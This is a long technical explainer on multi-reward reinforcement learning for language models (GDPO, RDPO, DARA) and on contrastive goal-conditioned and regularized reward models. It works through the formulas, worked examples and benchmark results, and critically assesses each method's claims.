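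The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B. With rewards for passing tests and for short solutions, GDPO raised the average pass rate on four benchmarks from 60.9% to 63.4%. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal (61.9% with GRPO and 62.0% with GDPO). However, GDPO's policy exceeded the length limit in 12.1% of answers, compared with 15.5% for GRPO's, and its code crashed or failed to compile in 12.8% of cases, compared with 14.2%.

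### An easy reward next to a hard one

In the mathematics runs with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell in the meantime. Writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. The obvious remedy is to give length a smaller weight, which GDPO applies after normalizing:

S_j = w₁ · A_1j + w₂ · A_2j

Lowering the weight on the length reward had surprisingly little effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 points. The policy clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was 0.25.

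Separate normalization can even make this problem worse. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, 15 are short enough, and the one long answer is correct. After normalization, a correct answer gets +1 for correctness and a wrong one gets −1. A short answer gets +0.26 for length, while the long one gets −3.87 because failing is unusual in this group. The correct long answer therefore totals −2.87 and a wrong short one −0.74, so GDPO discourages the correct answer more strongly. With GRPO the two would tie, since each earns one of the two rewards.

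Changing the reward itself works better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. In the example, seven answers now earn it. The long correct answer gets −0.88 for length and a total of +0.12, while a wrong short one gets −0.88 for length and a total of −1.88. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
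| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The last policy was more accurate than the untrained model and still kept most of its answers short. After this change, reducing the length weight also worked as intended, as smaller weights steadily produced more overlong answers.

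### RDPO: outliers and overlapping rewards

In May 2026, Bai, Liu and colleagues described two further problems with GDPO in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. They work at the Chinese company Meituan and were training its LongCat-Flash model on mathematics, code, instruction following and general writing in one run. Each task had its own two or three rewards. For example, writing used a rubric score, a reward model's score and a length reward.

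The first problem is that a single unusual answer can take up most of a group's update. Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5. GDPO's normalization gives about −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and +1.73, so the top answer accounts for half of the total signal and the other three look almost alike. RDPO's alternative, magnitude-aware quantile normalization, sorts the scores and compresses the gaps between neighbors:

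gap_j = log(1 + |r_(j+1) − r_j| / (β · s))

Here s is the spread of the middle half of the reward's values across the batch, and β controls the compression. The method then places the answers between 0 and 1, spaced in proportion to these gaps, and converts each position u into an advantage with

A_j = Φ⁻¹(u_j)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a share u of the curve's area to its left. A position of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28. If β · s is 0.1 and the positions run from 0.1 to 0.9, the four answers get −1.28, −0.82, −0.49 and +1.28. The top answer's share falls from a half to a third, and the differences among the others are visible again.

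The second problem is overlap. If the rubric score and the reward model's score mostly rise and fall together, adding both counts the same quality twice. RDPO therefore applies a step called whitening:

W = Σ^(−1/2) · A

where A is the list of an answer's normalized rewards and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each reward varies and how they vary together. The researchers update Σ throughout training. Whitening turns the rewards into signals that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and RDPO adds those up, followed by GDPO's batch normalization.

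Suppose all three writing rewards vary equally, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and length is unrelated to both. Whitening then gives the first two a weight of about 0.75 each in the final sum and length a weight of 1. This reduces the double counting, but it also makes brevity matter more relative to quality, which the developer may not want. With two equally variable rewards whose correlation is ρ, the result is their sum divided by √(1 + ρ). This doesn't change how the answers rank, only how much the task counts compared with the others. Three of Meituan's four tasks had two rewards, so whitening probably changed less there than the description suggests, except where the rewards varied by different amounts.

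Bai and colleagues first tested RDPO on a smaller model. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was 76.5% with GRPO, 78.6% with GDPO and 83.6% with RDPO. Adding either of RDPO's two steps to GDPO raised accuracy by about 3 points. RDPO also beat GDPO on every other test except the creative part of Arena Hard, where the score fell from 30.1 before training to 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. Either step alone scored better there than GDPO, so it isn't clear why the combination did worst.

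They then trained LongCat-Flash itself:

| Test | Before this training | GRPO | RDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Hard, creative | 70.6% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| Arena Hard, hard prompts | 49.4% | 65.8% | 76.1% |
| WritingBench | 83.2% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| IFEval | 86.1% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| GPQA | 66.4% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 92.7% | 89.0% | 91.5% |

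RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of the 14 tests in the full-scale comparison, with the largest gains in writing and open-ended chat. The creative score rose sharply, whereas it fell with the smaller model. This comparison didn't include GDPO, so some or even most of the gain could come from normalizing the rewards separately, which GDPO already does.

### DARA: rewards that rarely distinguish the answers

Zheng and colleagues looked at a different imbalance in October 2026. A reward teaches the policy something only if the answers in a group get different values for it. If all 16 answers are short enough, the length reward contributes zero to that group. Zheng and colleagues call a reward "active" in a group where its values differ, and they call the share of active groups its density, π. For a reward of 0 or 1 that each answer earns with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is active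 is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers and p at 0.5, nearly every group is active. At 0.99, only about 15% are.

GDPO gives a reward the same total strength in every active group, which the researchers measure as the sum of its squared advantages. Over a batch of B groups, that sum is

E = B · π · (G − 1)

So a reward that is active in 60% of groups supplies four times as much signal as one active in 15%, even though GDPO has put them on the same scale. Density-aware reward aggregation, or DARA, compensates by multiplying each reward's advantages by

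w = min(w_max, √(π_ref / π))

where π_ref is the highest density among the rewards and w_max is a limit, set to 5 in the mathematics experiments. The square root is there because the signal is measured in squares. The reward with a density of 15% gets a weight of √(60 / 15) = 2, which multiplies its signal by four. RDPO's whitening has a similar effect. If the rewards are uncorrelated and normalized as in GDPO, whitening them gives the same relative weights as DARA without its limit. Zheng and colleagues didn't test RDPO, so nobody has compared the two directly.

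In the earlier group of 16, a weight of 2 would change the long answer's length advantage from −3.87 to −7.75. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested two versions: DARA-Sym, which applies the weight to all advantages, and DARA-Asym, which applies it only to positive ones. Before batch normalization, DARA-Asym leaves the long answer at −3.87 and raises the short ones from +0.26 to +0.52.

Both versions learn sparse rewards faster. In tool calling with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the typical run reached a format reward of 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-7B took 56 steps with DARA-Asym and 50 with DARA-Sym to keep 99% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 142 for GDPO. Accuracy improved much less. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks after 50 steps:

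| Method | DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy | Over the limit | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: accuracy | Over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 58.26% | 9.73% | 62.14% | 8.07% |
| GDPO | 57.45% | 6.82% | 60.82% | 7.64% |
| DARA-Asym | 58.31% | 3.73% | 60.30% | 4.38% |
| DARA-Sym | 55.96% | 1.09% | 58.76% | 1.69% |

The final tool-calling results were also close. For the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 53.7% with GDPO, 53.6% with DARA-Asym and 54.2% with DARA-Sym. DARA made a bigger difference when the researchers added a third reward, for reasoning in at most 16 words. The share of correctly formatted answers in multi-turn conversations then fell from 91.4% to 83.2% with GDPO but stayed above 90% with DARA.

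Adjusting the weight during training seems better than fixing it at a high value. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a constant length weight of 5 produced fewer overlong answers than DARA-Asym (3.1% against 4.2%) but lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%. Developers can also make rewards active more often by sampling more answers per prompt. When Zheng and colleagues did this with the same total number of answers, GRPO and GDPO also learned the format sooner.

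### Which reward should win

Normalizing each reward separately keeps one from dominating because of its scale, and it preserves some distinctions that adding the rewards first would erase. It doesn't resolve conflicts between rewards that favor different answers. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three answers whose first reward is 1, 1, 0 and whose second is 0, 0, 1. All totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, and they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Normalization does turn the first reward into +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second into the same values with opposite signs. But with equal weights these cancel, so the policy learns nothing from this group under GDPO either. It can learn from the group only if the developer decides that one reward matters more.

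Other recent methods also make that decision, often without presenting it as one. According to Zheng and colleagues' comparison, SA-MRPO reduces a reward's weight as the policy gets close to its maximum. In its simplest form, it multiplies the length weight by 0.01 if 99% of answers are short enough. DARA would increase the weight in the same situation, to about 2.6 if another reward were active in every group. A developer who is satisfied with 99% would want SA-MRPO's rule, and one who needs every answer to be short enough would want DARA's. GD²PO drops answers whose rewards point in opposite directions, so the policy doesn't learn from those conflicts.

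RDPO also trains with one reward depending on another, which makes the priority between them explicit. When the rubric reward is below 0.5, the reward model's score can't exceed it, so polished writing can't make up for missing the main requirements. Failing any essential criterion also sets the whole rubric reward to zero. The dangerous sodium bicarbonate answer won under ordinary rubric scoring, but this rule would have prevented that.

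Even the choice of metric can favor one goal over another. Zheng and colleagues compare methods on both goals at once by reporting the share of answers that are correct and within the length limit. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, DARA-Asym scores highest at 57.8%, followed by GRPO at 56.7% and GDPO at 56.5%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO leads with 60.5%. But this metric counts a correct answer of 4,001 tokens, just over the limit, the same as a wrong one. The untrained DeepSeek model therefore scores only 36.3%, although it solves more of the problems than any of the trained versions.

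## Goal-conditioned reward models: training the representation

GDPO and its successors change how rewards are processed after the reward models produce them. Nath and colleagues at Scale AI instead changed the reward model's internal representations. Their method, presented at NeurIPS in 2024 and based on an idea from robotics, adds a loss on the hidden vectors so that the representation partway through an answer reflects whether the answer is going well. It uses ordinary preference pairs and so avoids the cost of labeling sentences or steps.

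### Why similarity can estimate the chance of reaching a goal

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent receives a goal along with its current situation. A robot arm might get a picture of a puck in one corner of a table and have to move the puck there. Writing a separate reward for every goal would be a lot of work. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can instead learn from recordings of its own behavior, by working out which situations tend to follow which actions.

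They train a critic f(s, a, g), where s is the current state, a an action and g a possible future state. One network turns the state and action into a vector, another turns the future state into a vector, and f is the inner product of the two. Each state-action pair in the recordings gets two future states to compare with. The positive one is a state the agent really reached later in the same recording, and the negative one comes from a random place in the data. Training teaches the critic to tell them apart by maximizing

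log σ(f⁺) + log(1 − σ(f⁻))

where f⁺ is the critic's output for the positive state and f⁻ its output for the negative one.

Suppose the puck ends up in the corner three times as often after a certain push as it does in the recordings overall. Then, among all the times the critic sees this push paired with this corner, three out of four are positive examples. The best it can do is to set σ(f) to 0.75, which makes f equal to log 3, or about 1.1. In general, the best critic is

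f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of reaching g after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is how common g is overall. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest f is also the one most likely to lead to the goal. If a different push makes the corner half as likely as usual, its f is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the agent should prefer the first push.

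The method gives more weight to reaching g in the near future by picking a positive state k steps ahead with probability proportional to γᵏ, where γ is slightly below one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this discounted chance of reaching g equals a Q-function, the total future reward an agent can expect after taking an action. The reward is the probability of being at the goal on the next step, multiplied by 1 − γ. So by learning which vectors should be similar, the critic also learns how valuable each action is for each goal.

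The estimate reflects the behavior in the recordings, so an action may get a low value because the agent usually failed to reach the goal afterward, even if a more skillful agent could have reached it.

In simulations, the method was the only one to learn to move an object from one bin to another when the agent received exact positions. When the agent received camera images instead, the method succeeded less than half the time, but the others made no progress. It also beat every alternative on five of six maze tasks where the agent could learn only from existing recordings.

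### From robot movements to preference pairs

To apply this to text, Nath and colleagues treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. A language model's representation at a token depends on that token and the text before it, so one vector can represent both the state and the action. The goal state is the representation at another token. The same model computes both vectors, and f is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

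For each preference pair, the method samples four tokens at random:

- The **positive pair** is a source token from the preferred answer and a goal token from later in the same answer.
- The **negative pair** is a source token from anywhere in the preferred answer and a goal token from anywhere in the dispreferred one.

The contrastive loss is

contrastive loss = −log σ(f⁺) − log(1 − σ(f⁻))

Suppose the positive pair has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the negative pair has one of −0.2. The first term of the loss is then 0.44 and the second is 0.60, for a total of about 1.04. If both cosines were zero, the loss would be 1.39. The lowest possible loss is 0.63, when the cosines are 1 and −1.

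The paper prints this loss without the minus signs. Eysenbach and colleagues also write it that way, but they maximize it, whereas Nath's team adds it to a loss that training minimizes. Minimizing the printed formula would push the representations of good answers away from each other and towards those of bad answers, so the missing signs are almost certainly a mistake.

The reward model trains on both objectives at once:

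total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.5 × contrastive loss

With the cosines above and a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.37, the total is 0.37 + 0.52 = 0.89. The team tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5 because training was most stable at that value.

Ordinary training already has a similar effect at the end of an answer. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a training step on a preference pair also raises the scores of other answers whose final representations align with the preferred answer's. The contrastive term extends this effect to earlier tokens.

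Applying the method to text weakens the link to probabilities. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the critic can't represent a goal as more than about 2.7 times as likely as usual. The method also samples later tokens without favoring nearby ones. Its negative examples come from a bad answer to the same prompt, so the critic learns how much more a state resembles the continuation of a good answer than part of a bad one. Nath and colleagues call the resulting similarity a Q-value, but it is safer to read it as a measure of resemblance to good answers than as the chance of finishing correctly.

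### One goal state for every problem

When the reward model reads a new answer, it doesn't know how the answer will end, so it needs some other goal state to compare with. The team uses an average over the preferred answers in the training data:

h_goal = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

where each h is the representation at the last token of one preferred answer. The Q-value at any token of a new answer is the cosine similarity between the representation there and h_goal.

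This vector is the same for every problem, so it can only capture what the ends of correct solutions have in common, not the solution to any particular one. It is somewhat surprising that this works, because training compared tokens within single answers and never used an average.

Training also differs from use in that the source tokens always come from preferred answers, while the reward model later has to judge bad answers too. This probably does little harm. Cosine similarity is symmetric and one model computes both vectors, so pushing a bad goal away from a good source also pushes a bad source away from a good goal.

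Filtering by Q-value worked less well when the researchers added dispreferred answers to the average. Adding more preferred answers let them discard more solutions while keeping a similar proportion of correct ones. When they took each vector from a random token instead of the last one, filtering gave an accuracy of 57.3% on the MATH problems, down from 59.6%, but there was almost no difference on easier problems.

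### Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones

For the main experiments, the team used a public collection of solutions that the language model Mixtral-8x7B had written to training problems from GSM8K and MATH. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem, which gave 257,584 pairs covering 12,518 problems. A solution counted as preferred if its final answer was right, so nobody had to compare solutions by hand. Solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning therefore also counted as preferred.

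The reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama that solves problems by writing Python programs. The researchers trained one copy with the Bradley–Terry loss alone and another with the added contrastive term, then measured how well each distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. The last row below shows a variant that took its goal states from randomly chosen answers, not necessarily to the same problem. The numbers are AUROC:

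| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | algebra222 | GSM-Hard | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.850 | 0.768 | 0.829 | 0.775 | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.879 | 0.781 | 0.854 | 0.819 | 0.841 |
| Contrastive, random goals | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.832 | 0.716 | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.802 |

The contrastive term raised AUROC by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH, the two datasets whose training problems supplied the pairs. The average gain on the other five sets was 0.04, with the largest (0.08) on SVAMP. These five also consist of math problems, many of them simple word problems, so they test generalization only to modestly different problems.

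The random-goal variant, which is closer to the robotics recipe of drawing negative states from anywhere in the data, gave almost no benefit. On the five unfamiliar sets, it did worse on average than the ordinary reward model. So the improvement seems to come mainly from contrasting good and bad answers to the same problem, and much less from bringing states on one path closer together. A random answer to another problem is easy to recognize by its topic, so the model can push it away without learning anything about correctness.

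The team seems to have trained each reward model only once, so the smaller gaps, such as 0.013 on GSM-Hard, may be due to chance. The improvement across all seven sets is more convincing than the improvement on any one set.

AUROC alone can't show whether the contrastive model got better at ranking solutions to the same problem or at putting scores for different problems on a common scale. A separate test showed that ranking within a problem improved a good deal. For each problem, each model chose the solution it scored highest out of 50. On MATH, the contrastive model's choice was correct 51.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary model. On GSM8K, the figures were 84.6% and 80.8%.

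Both models still did worse than taking the most common answer among the 50 solutions, which was correct 55.6% of the time on MATH and 84.8% on GSM8K. Taking the most common answer among the contrastive model's five highest-scored solutions did better, with 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8K. The ordinary model's top five gave 54.0% and 84.3%, slightly worse than voting over all 50 solutions.

### Discarding solutions that go wrong

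A developer can use Q-values to drop a solution before it is finished. Nath and colleagues computed them at every token of the same 50 solutions, discarded any solution where a Q-value fell below zero, and took the most common answer among the rest.

| | GSM8K, all 50 | GSM8K, filtered | MATH, all 50 | MATH, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the vote | 84.8% | 86.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
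| Correct solutions among those kept | 74.9% | 84.0% | 40.2% | 52.0% |
| Solutions discarded | – | 35.9% | – | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved | – | 25.5% | – | 55.6% |

The filter discards many correct solutions along with the wrong ones. If we treat the MATH averages as describing one typical problem, about 20 of its 50 solutions are correct. The filter keeps 17, about 9 of them correct, so it removes 22 of the 30 wrong solutions and 11 of the 20 correct ones. The true loss of correct solutions is probably smaller, since the filter is likely to keep more solutions to easy problems, but it's still substantial. Voting still works as long as the right answer is the most common one that remains. Losing correct solutions matters more when a developer generates only a few.

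Filtering gives the vote almost the same accuracy as keeping the five highest-scored solutions, but it could save computation, since a system could stop writing a solution as soon as a Q-value turned negative. The savings in the table assume this early stopping but are calculated from finished solutions, and they don't include the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a policy of the same size.

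Q-values can also show roughly where a solution goes wrong. One problem asks for the total cost of a bakery order that includes three dozen donuts at $68 per dozen. The program multiplies the price per dozen by 12, as if it were the price of one donut. The Q-value quickly turns negative at the mistake, according to Scale AI's summary of the work.

The paper's appendix also contains examples where the Q-values are noisy and don't locate the error. The team didn't measure how often the Q-values locate errors correctly, and a heat map that looks right on selected examples is weak evidence. There is better evidence that the contrastive model judges unfinished solutions more reliably. When the researchers showed both reward models only the first part of each solution, the contrastive one usually had the higher AUROC, and its accuracy rose more steadily as it saw more of the text.

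### Training a policy on the contrastive scores

The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama policy on 49,815 problems, using PPO with each reward model. They also trained it on the preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs for the trained policies.

| Policy | GSM8K | MATH | algebra222 | GSM-Hard | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
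| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 75.9 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 60.1 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 79.6 |
| Trained with DPO only | 80.1 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 76.9 | 90.3 | 76.6 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 79.3 | 43.4 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| PPO, contrastive reward model | 80.5 | 45.1 | 70.9 | 62.7 | 79.5 | 93.6 | 81.2 |

The contrastive reward model gave the best policy on every set. Its lead over the ordinary reward model averaged 1.7 points, weighted by the number of problems in each set. DPO came close on GSM8K and MATH, but on all five unfamiliar sets it left the policy worse than before training and 2.6 to 6.1 points behind the contrastive policy. The ordinary reward model also helped little, lowering accuracy on four of the seven sets.

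The largest gain, 5.1 points on algebra222, is the least reliable. That set has only 222 problems, so 5 points is about 11 problems, and in another experiment the ordinary policy's accuracy on it rose from 66.3% to 72.5% after one more pass through the training problems. The four runs differed only in how PPO started and in the order of the problems. They apparently shared one reward model of each kind, so the paper's narrow error bars don't include the variation that would come from retraining the reward models.

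The 1.7-point gain is small compared with the improvement in AUROC. Nath and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible. The reward models learned only from solutions generated by Mixtral, but during PPO they scored CodeLlama's solutions, which may contain different mistakes. Nath and colleagues didn't take the obvious next step of collecting pairs from the policy itself and retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

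In longer runs, the researchers made five passes over the problems instead of one. Between the first pass and the fifth, the unweighted average accuracy on the seven sets rose from 71.3% to 72.9% with the ordinary reward model and from 72.9% to 74.2% with the contrastive one. The ordinary reward model therefore needed five passes to match the contrastive one's result after the first pass, though each model was run only once. Accuracy didn't fall in either run, so there was no clear overoptimization. The researchers give the low learning rate as one possible reason.

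### Helpfulness and steering a chatbot

To test whether the method also helps outside mathematics, the researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Pairwise accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5% on about 8,550 test pairs. With that many pairs, the difference is unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be in the test set, but again each model was apparently trained only once.

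They also used the representations to steer a Llama chatbot without training it further. They took 20 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, that scored highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, and averaged their representations into a goal state, which they call a prototype. As Llama wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several possible continuations and favored those that were probable under Llama and had representations close to the prototype.

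For comparison, the team fine-tuned Llama on the same 20 answers and ran the same kind of search using that model's own confidence. GPT-4 then judged which answer was better on each quality, across about 1,790 prompts:

| Quality | Fine-tuned model wins | Prototype wins | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 45.2% | 54.8% | 9.6 points |
| Correctness | 43.9% | 56.1% | 12.2 points |
| Coherence | 41.8% | 58.3% | 16.5 points |
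| Complexity | 39.2% | 60.8% | 21.6 points |

The paper's abstract reports that steering "improves helpfulness by 9.6%", which is the gap between the two win rates. GPT-4 found the steered answer more helpful in about 55 of 100 comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference.

It's also unclear how much of this gap comes from contrastive training. The experiments didn't include a prototype made from an ordinary reward model's representations or a search guided by an ordinary reward score, and either might have done about as well. Fine-tuning a model on only 20 examples is a weak alternative.

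Answer length could also have contributed to the gap. In one example, the fine-tuned and steered models both identify a text as coming from a prose poem, but the steered model adds a vague definition of prose poetry. Model judges often favor longer answers, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths. The gap was largest for complexity, where extra text helps most directly.

The team calls this fine-grained control, but the experiment tested only one prototype, built from answers that were good in all four ways. It doesn't show that a developer could make answers more complex without changing the other qualities, which one can try to do with separate rewards by changing their weights.

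### When the reward and the Q-value are nearly the same

The reward for the whole answer and the Q-value for its progress are almost identical, although the contrastive term was supposed to give developers two separate signals. Their correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 at points between 20% and 80% of the way through a solution.

The formulas for the reward and the Q-value suggest why. With a linear head, the reward is w · h + b, and the Q-value is h_goal · h divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the representations have similar lengths and training turns w towards h_goal, the reward and the Q-value rise and fall together, which seems to be what happened.

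Filtering by the partial reward might therefore work about as well as filtering by the Q-value, though the paper doesn't test this. The Q-value has the practical advantage of a natural cutoff at a cosine of zero, because the contrastive loss pushes good pairs above zero and bad pairs below. The reward's zero point is arbitrary, so a developer would have to find a cutoff by experiment.

The overlap also lets an unfinished answer get a high reward just for being on the right track. This is useful for deciding which solutions to continue, but a final reward should usually take into account whether the answer is complete. Nath and colleagues give the example of creative writing, where half a story shouldn't score as high as a whole one. They also recognized that a policy might exploit the overlap, so they ran PPO for five passes.

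Replacing the linear head with a small neural network partly separated the signals, but their correlation was still between 0.87 and 0.92. The change also lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.832 on GSM8K and from 0.708 to 0.693 on MATH.

### Few direct tests since 2024

In all of these comparisons, the baseline is an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs as the contrastive one. Nath and colleagues didn't compare the contrastive model with one that had gone through preference model pretraining, or with one trained on labeled spans or steps. Their results therefore show that the contrastive term improves standard training, but not whether it helps more than collecting more forum votes or a few thousand step labels. The approaches could be combined, since forum votes come in pairs that the contrastive loss could use directly.

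The policy is also weak by current standards. It solved 43.6% of MATH before training, while the small reasoning models in the GDPO experiments could solve many competition problems that are much harder. We don't yet know whether the contrastive term still helps a reward model that starts from a stronger language model. No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiments.

The closest follow-up is *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, an unreviewed project report from Princeton by Shah, Wang and Yan. They tried to use a contrastive critic as an extra reward during policy training, alongside a check of the final answer. Nath's team had proposed adding Q-values to policy training but hadn't tried it.

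The task was Countdown, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 2 and 6 can make 8 as (6 − 2) × (5 − 3). The Princeton researchers first built critics from language models, as Nath's team had done, but models with 3 billion parameters were too slow and smaller ones learned little. The researchers then switched to a network with fewer than a million parameters that takes only the numbers as input.

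Their first version of this network learned a shortcut. Its inputs were the starting numbers, an intermediate set and a later set that served as the goal, and it learned to judge whether the goal was reachable from the starting numbers. In real use the goal is always reachable, because every puzzle has a solution, so the network's output was not useful for judging the steps in between. The researchers fixed this by hiding the starting numbers and always using the final target as the goal.

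Even the corrected critic made the trained policies worse. With GRPO and a check of the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 80% of the puzzles and Llama 3.1 8B about 75%. Adding the critic's feedback lowered these rates to about 70% and 63%, although it helped Llama slightly in the first half of training. When Shah and colleagues replaced the critic with a program that used exhaustive search to check whether the target was still reachable, Qwen solved about 90%.

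Accurate feedback on intermediate steps was therefore valuable, but the learned critic was too noisy to provide it. The experiment differed too much from the 2024 work to count as a failed replication. The critic was tiny, it learned from synthetic solutions without preference pairs, and it scored intermediate steps, whereas Nath's reward model gave PPO one score per answer. Still, the result suggests that a critic can be good enough to improve a final score, or to filter solutions before a vote, but not to reward every step.

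Other researchers have used similar comparisons in simpler ways. *CLUE* (2025) leaves the language model unchanged. It measures how the hidden states shift between the start and end of the model's reasoning, and checks whether that shift is closer to the average for successful solutions or the average for failed ones. Its average of failures has no counterpart in Nath's method, which compares only with good answers. *CARFT* (2025) compares each wrong solution with a written solution to the same problem and gives partial credit equal to

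reward = 0.1 × similarity + 0.2

A wrong solution with a similarity of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.25, and the reward can't exceed 0.3. Here each problem has its own goal, so the method doesn't rely on one average for all problems, but it requires a good solution to every training problem.

Researchers have developed the contrastive method further in control tasks and puzzles. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) uses one encoder for the current state and the goal, as Nath's team did, and searches for solutions to combinatorial puzzles by moving to states closer to the goal. *PRTS* (2026) replaces the goal state with a written instruction to a robot. Many steps in a training batch then share a goal, so the loss has to allow for several correct matches.

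*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another improvement, called TD InfoNCE, which lets a critic combine parts of different recordings. If an agent went from A to B in one recording and from B to C in another, the critic can learn that C is reachable from A. Nath's positive pairs always come from a single answer, so the loss never directly teaches the reward model that a promising start to one solution could lead to the successful ending of another.

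## Other ways to shape a reward model's representation

The contrastive loss in the goal-conditioned method is based on the assumption that the parts of good answers should have similar representations. Other researchers have added different terms to the Bradley–Terry loss, based on other ideas of what makes a representation good. A good representation might preserve what the model has already learned about language, leave out details unrelated to people's preferences, or predict at every token how good the finished answer will be.

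### Preserving what the language model knows

A new reward model has a pretrained body and a head with random weights. Early in training, the gradient reaches the body through those random weights, so it can change the representation in ways that have little to do with quality. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this can make a fine-tuned model worse on unfamiliar data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this without freezing the body, because a reward model with a frozen body did worst in their tests.

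Their Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM, keeps the language model's usual last layer next to the reward head. Both layers read the same representation, and training combines two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

text loss = −log σ(β log π(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model's language layer gives to the preferred answer y, and α and β are constants. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of an answer from −50 to −40, the text loss falls from about 5.0 to 4.0. For answers this improbable, the text loss is almost the same as ordinary language-modeling loss multiplied by β. The body therefore has to keep information for writing good answers as well as scoring them. Anthropic's PMP used a similar term, but GRM applies it during fine-tuning on preference labels and requires no extra data.

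Yang and colleagues derived this loss from a hypothetical setup in which an adversarial policy maximizes the reward model's scores while the reward model is trained to keep those scores low. With a KL penalty, the adversary's best policy has the same known formula that POLAR starts from. Substituting that formula gives the Bradley–Terry loss plus two losses on text, one for imitating preferred answers and one from DPO. In the derivation, the reward fully determines the policy, but GRM gives the text loss its own output layer. The derivation therefore motivates GRM but doesn't prove that it resists an adversary.

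The reward models in the main experiment were based on Gemma 2B and trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two sets with unfamiliar prompts. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the last column uses human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
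| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Average of three models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Average of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

On both unfamiliar sets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. GRM requires training only one model.

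A larger model based on Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on RewardBench. GRM raised its average from 76.3% to 79.5% with the larger dataset and from 68.2% to 78.3% with the smaller one, which had 40,000 pairs. About six points of the second gain came from the reasoning tests, where results were erratic. With the smaller dataset, GRM scored 82.5% on reasoning, label smoothing 79.7%, the ordinary model 57.9%, and a version that added a margin to the loss 43.6%. A developer should therefore probably expect a gain of less than ten points.

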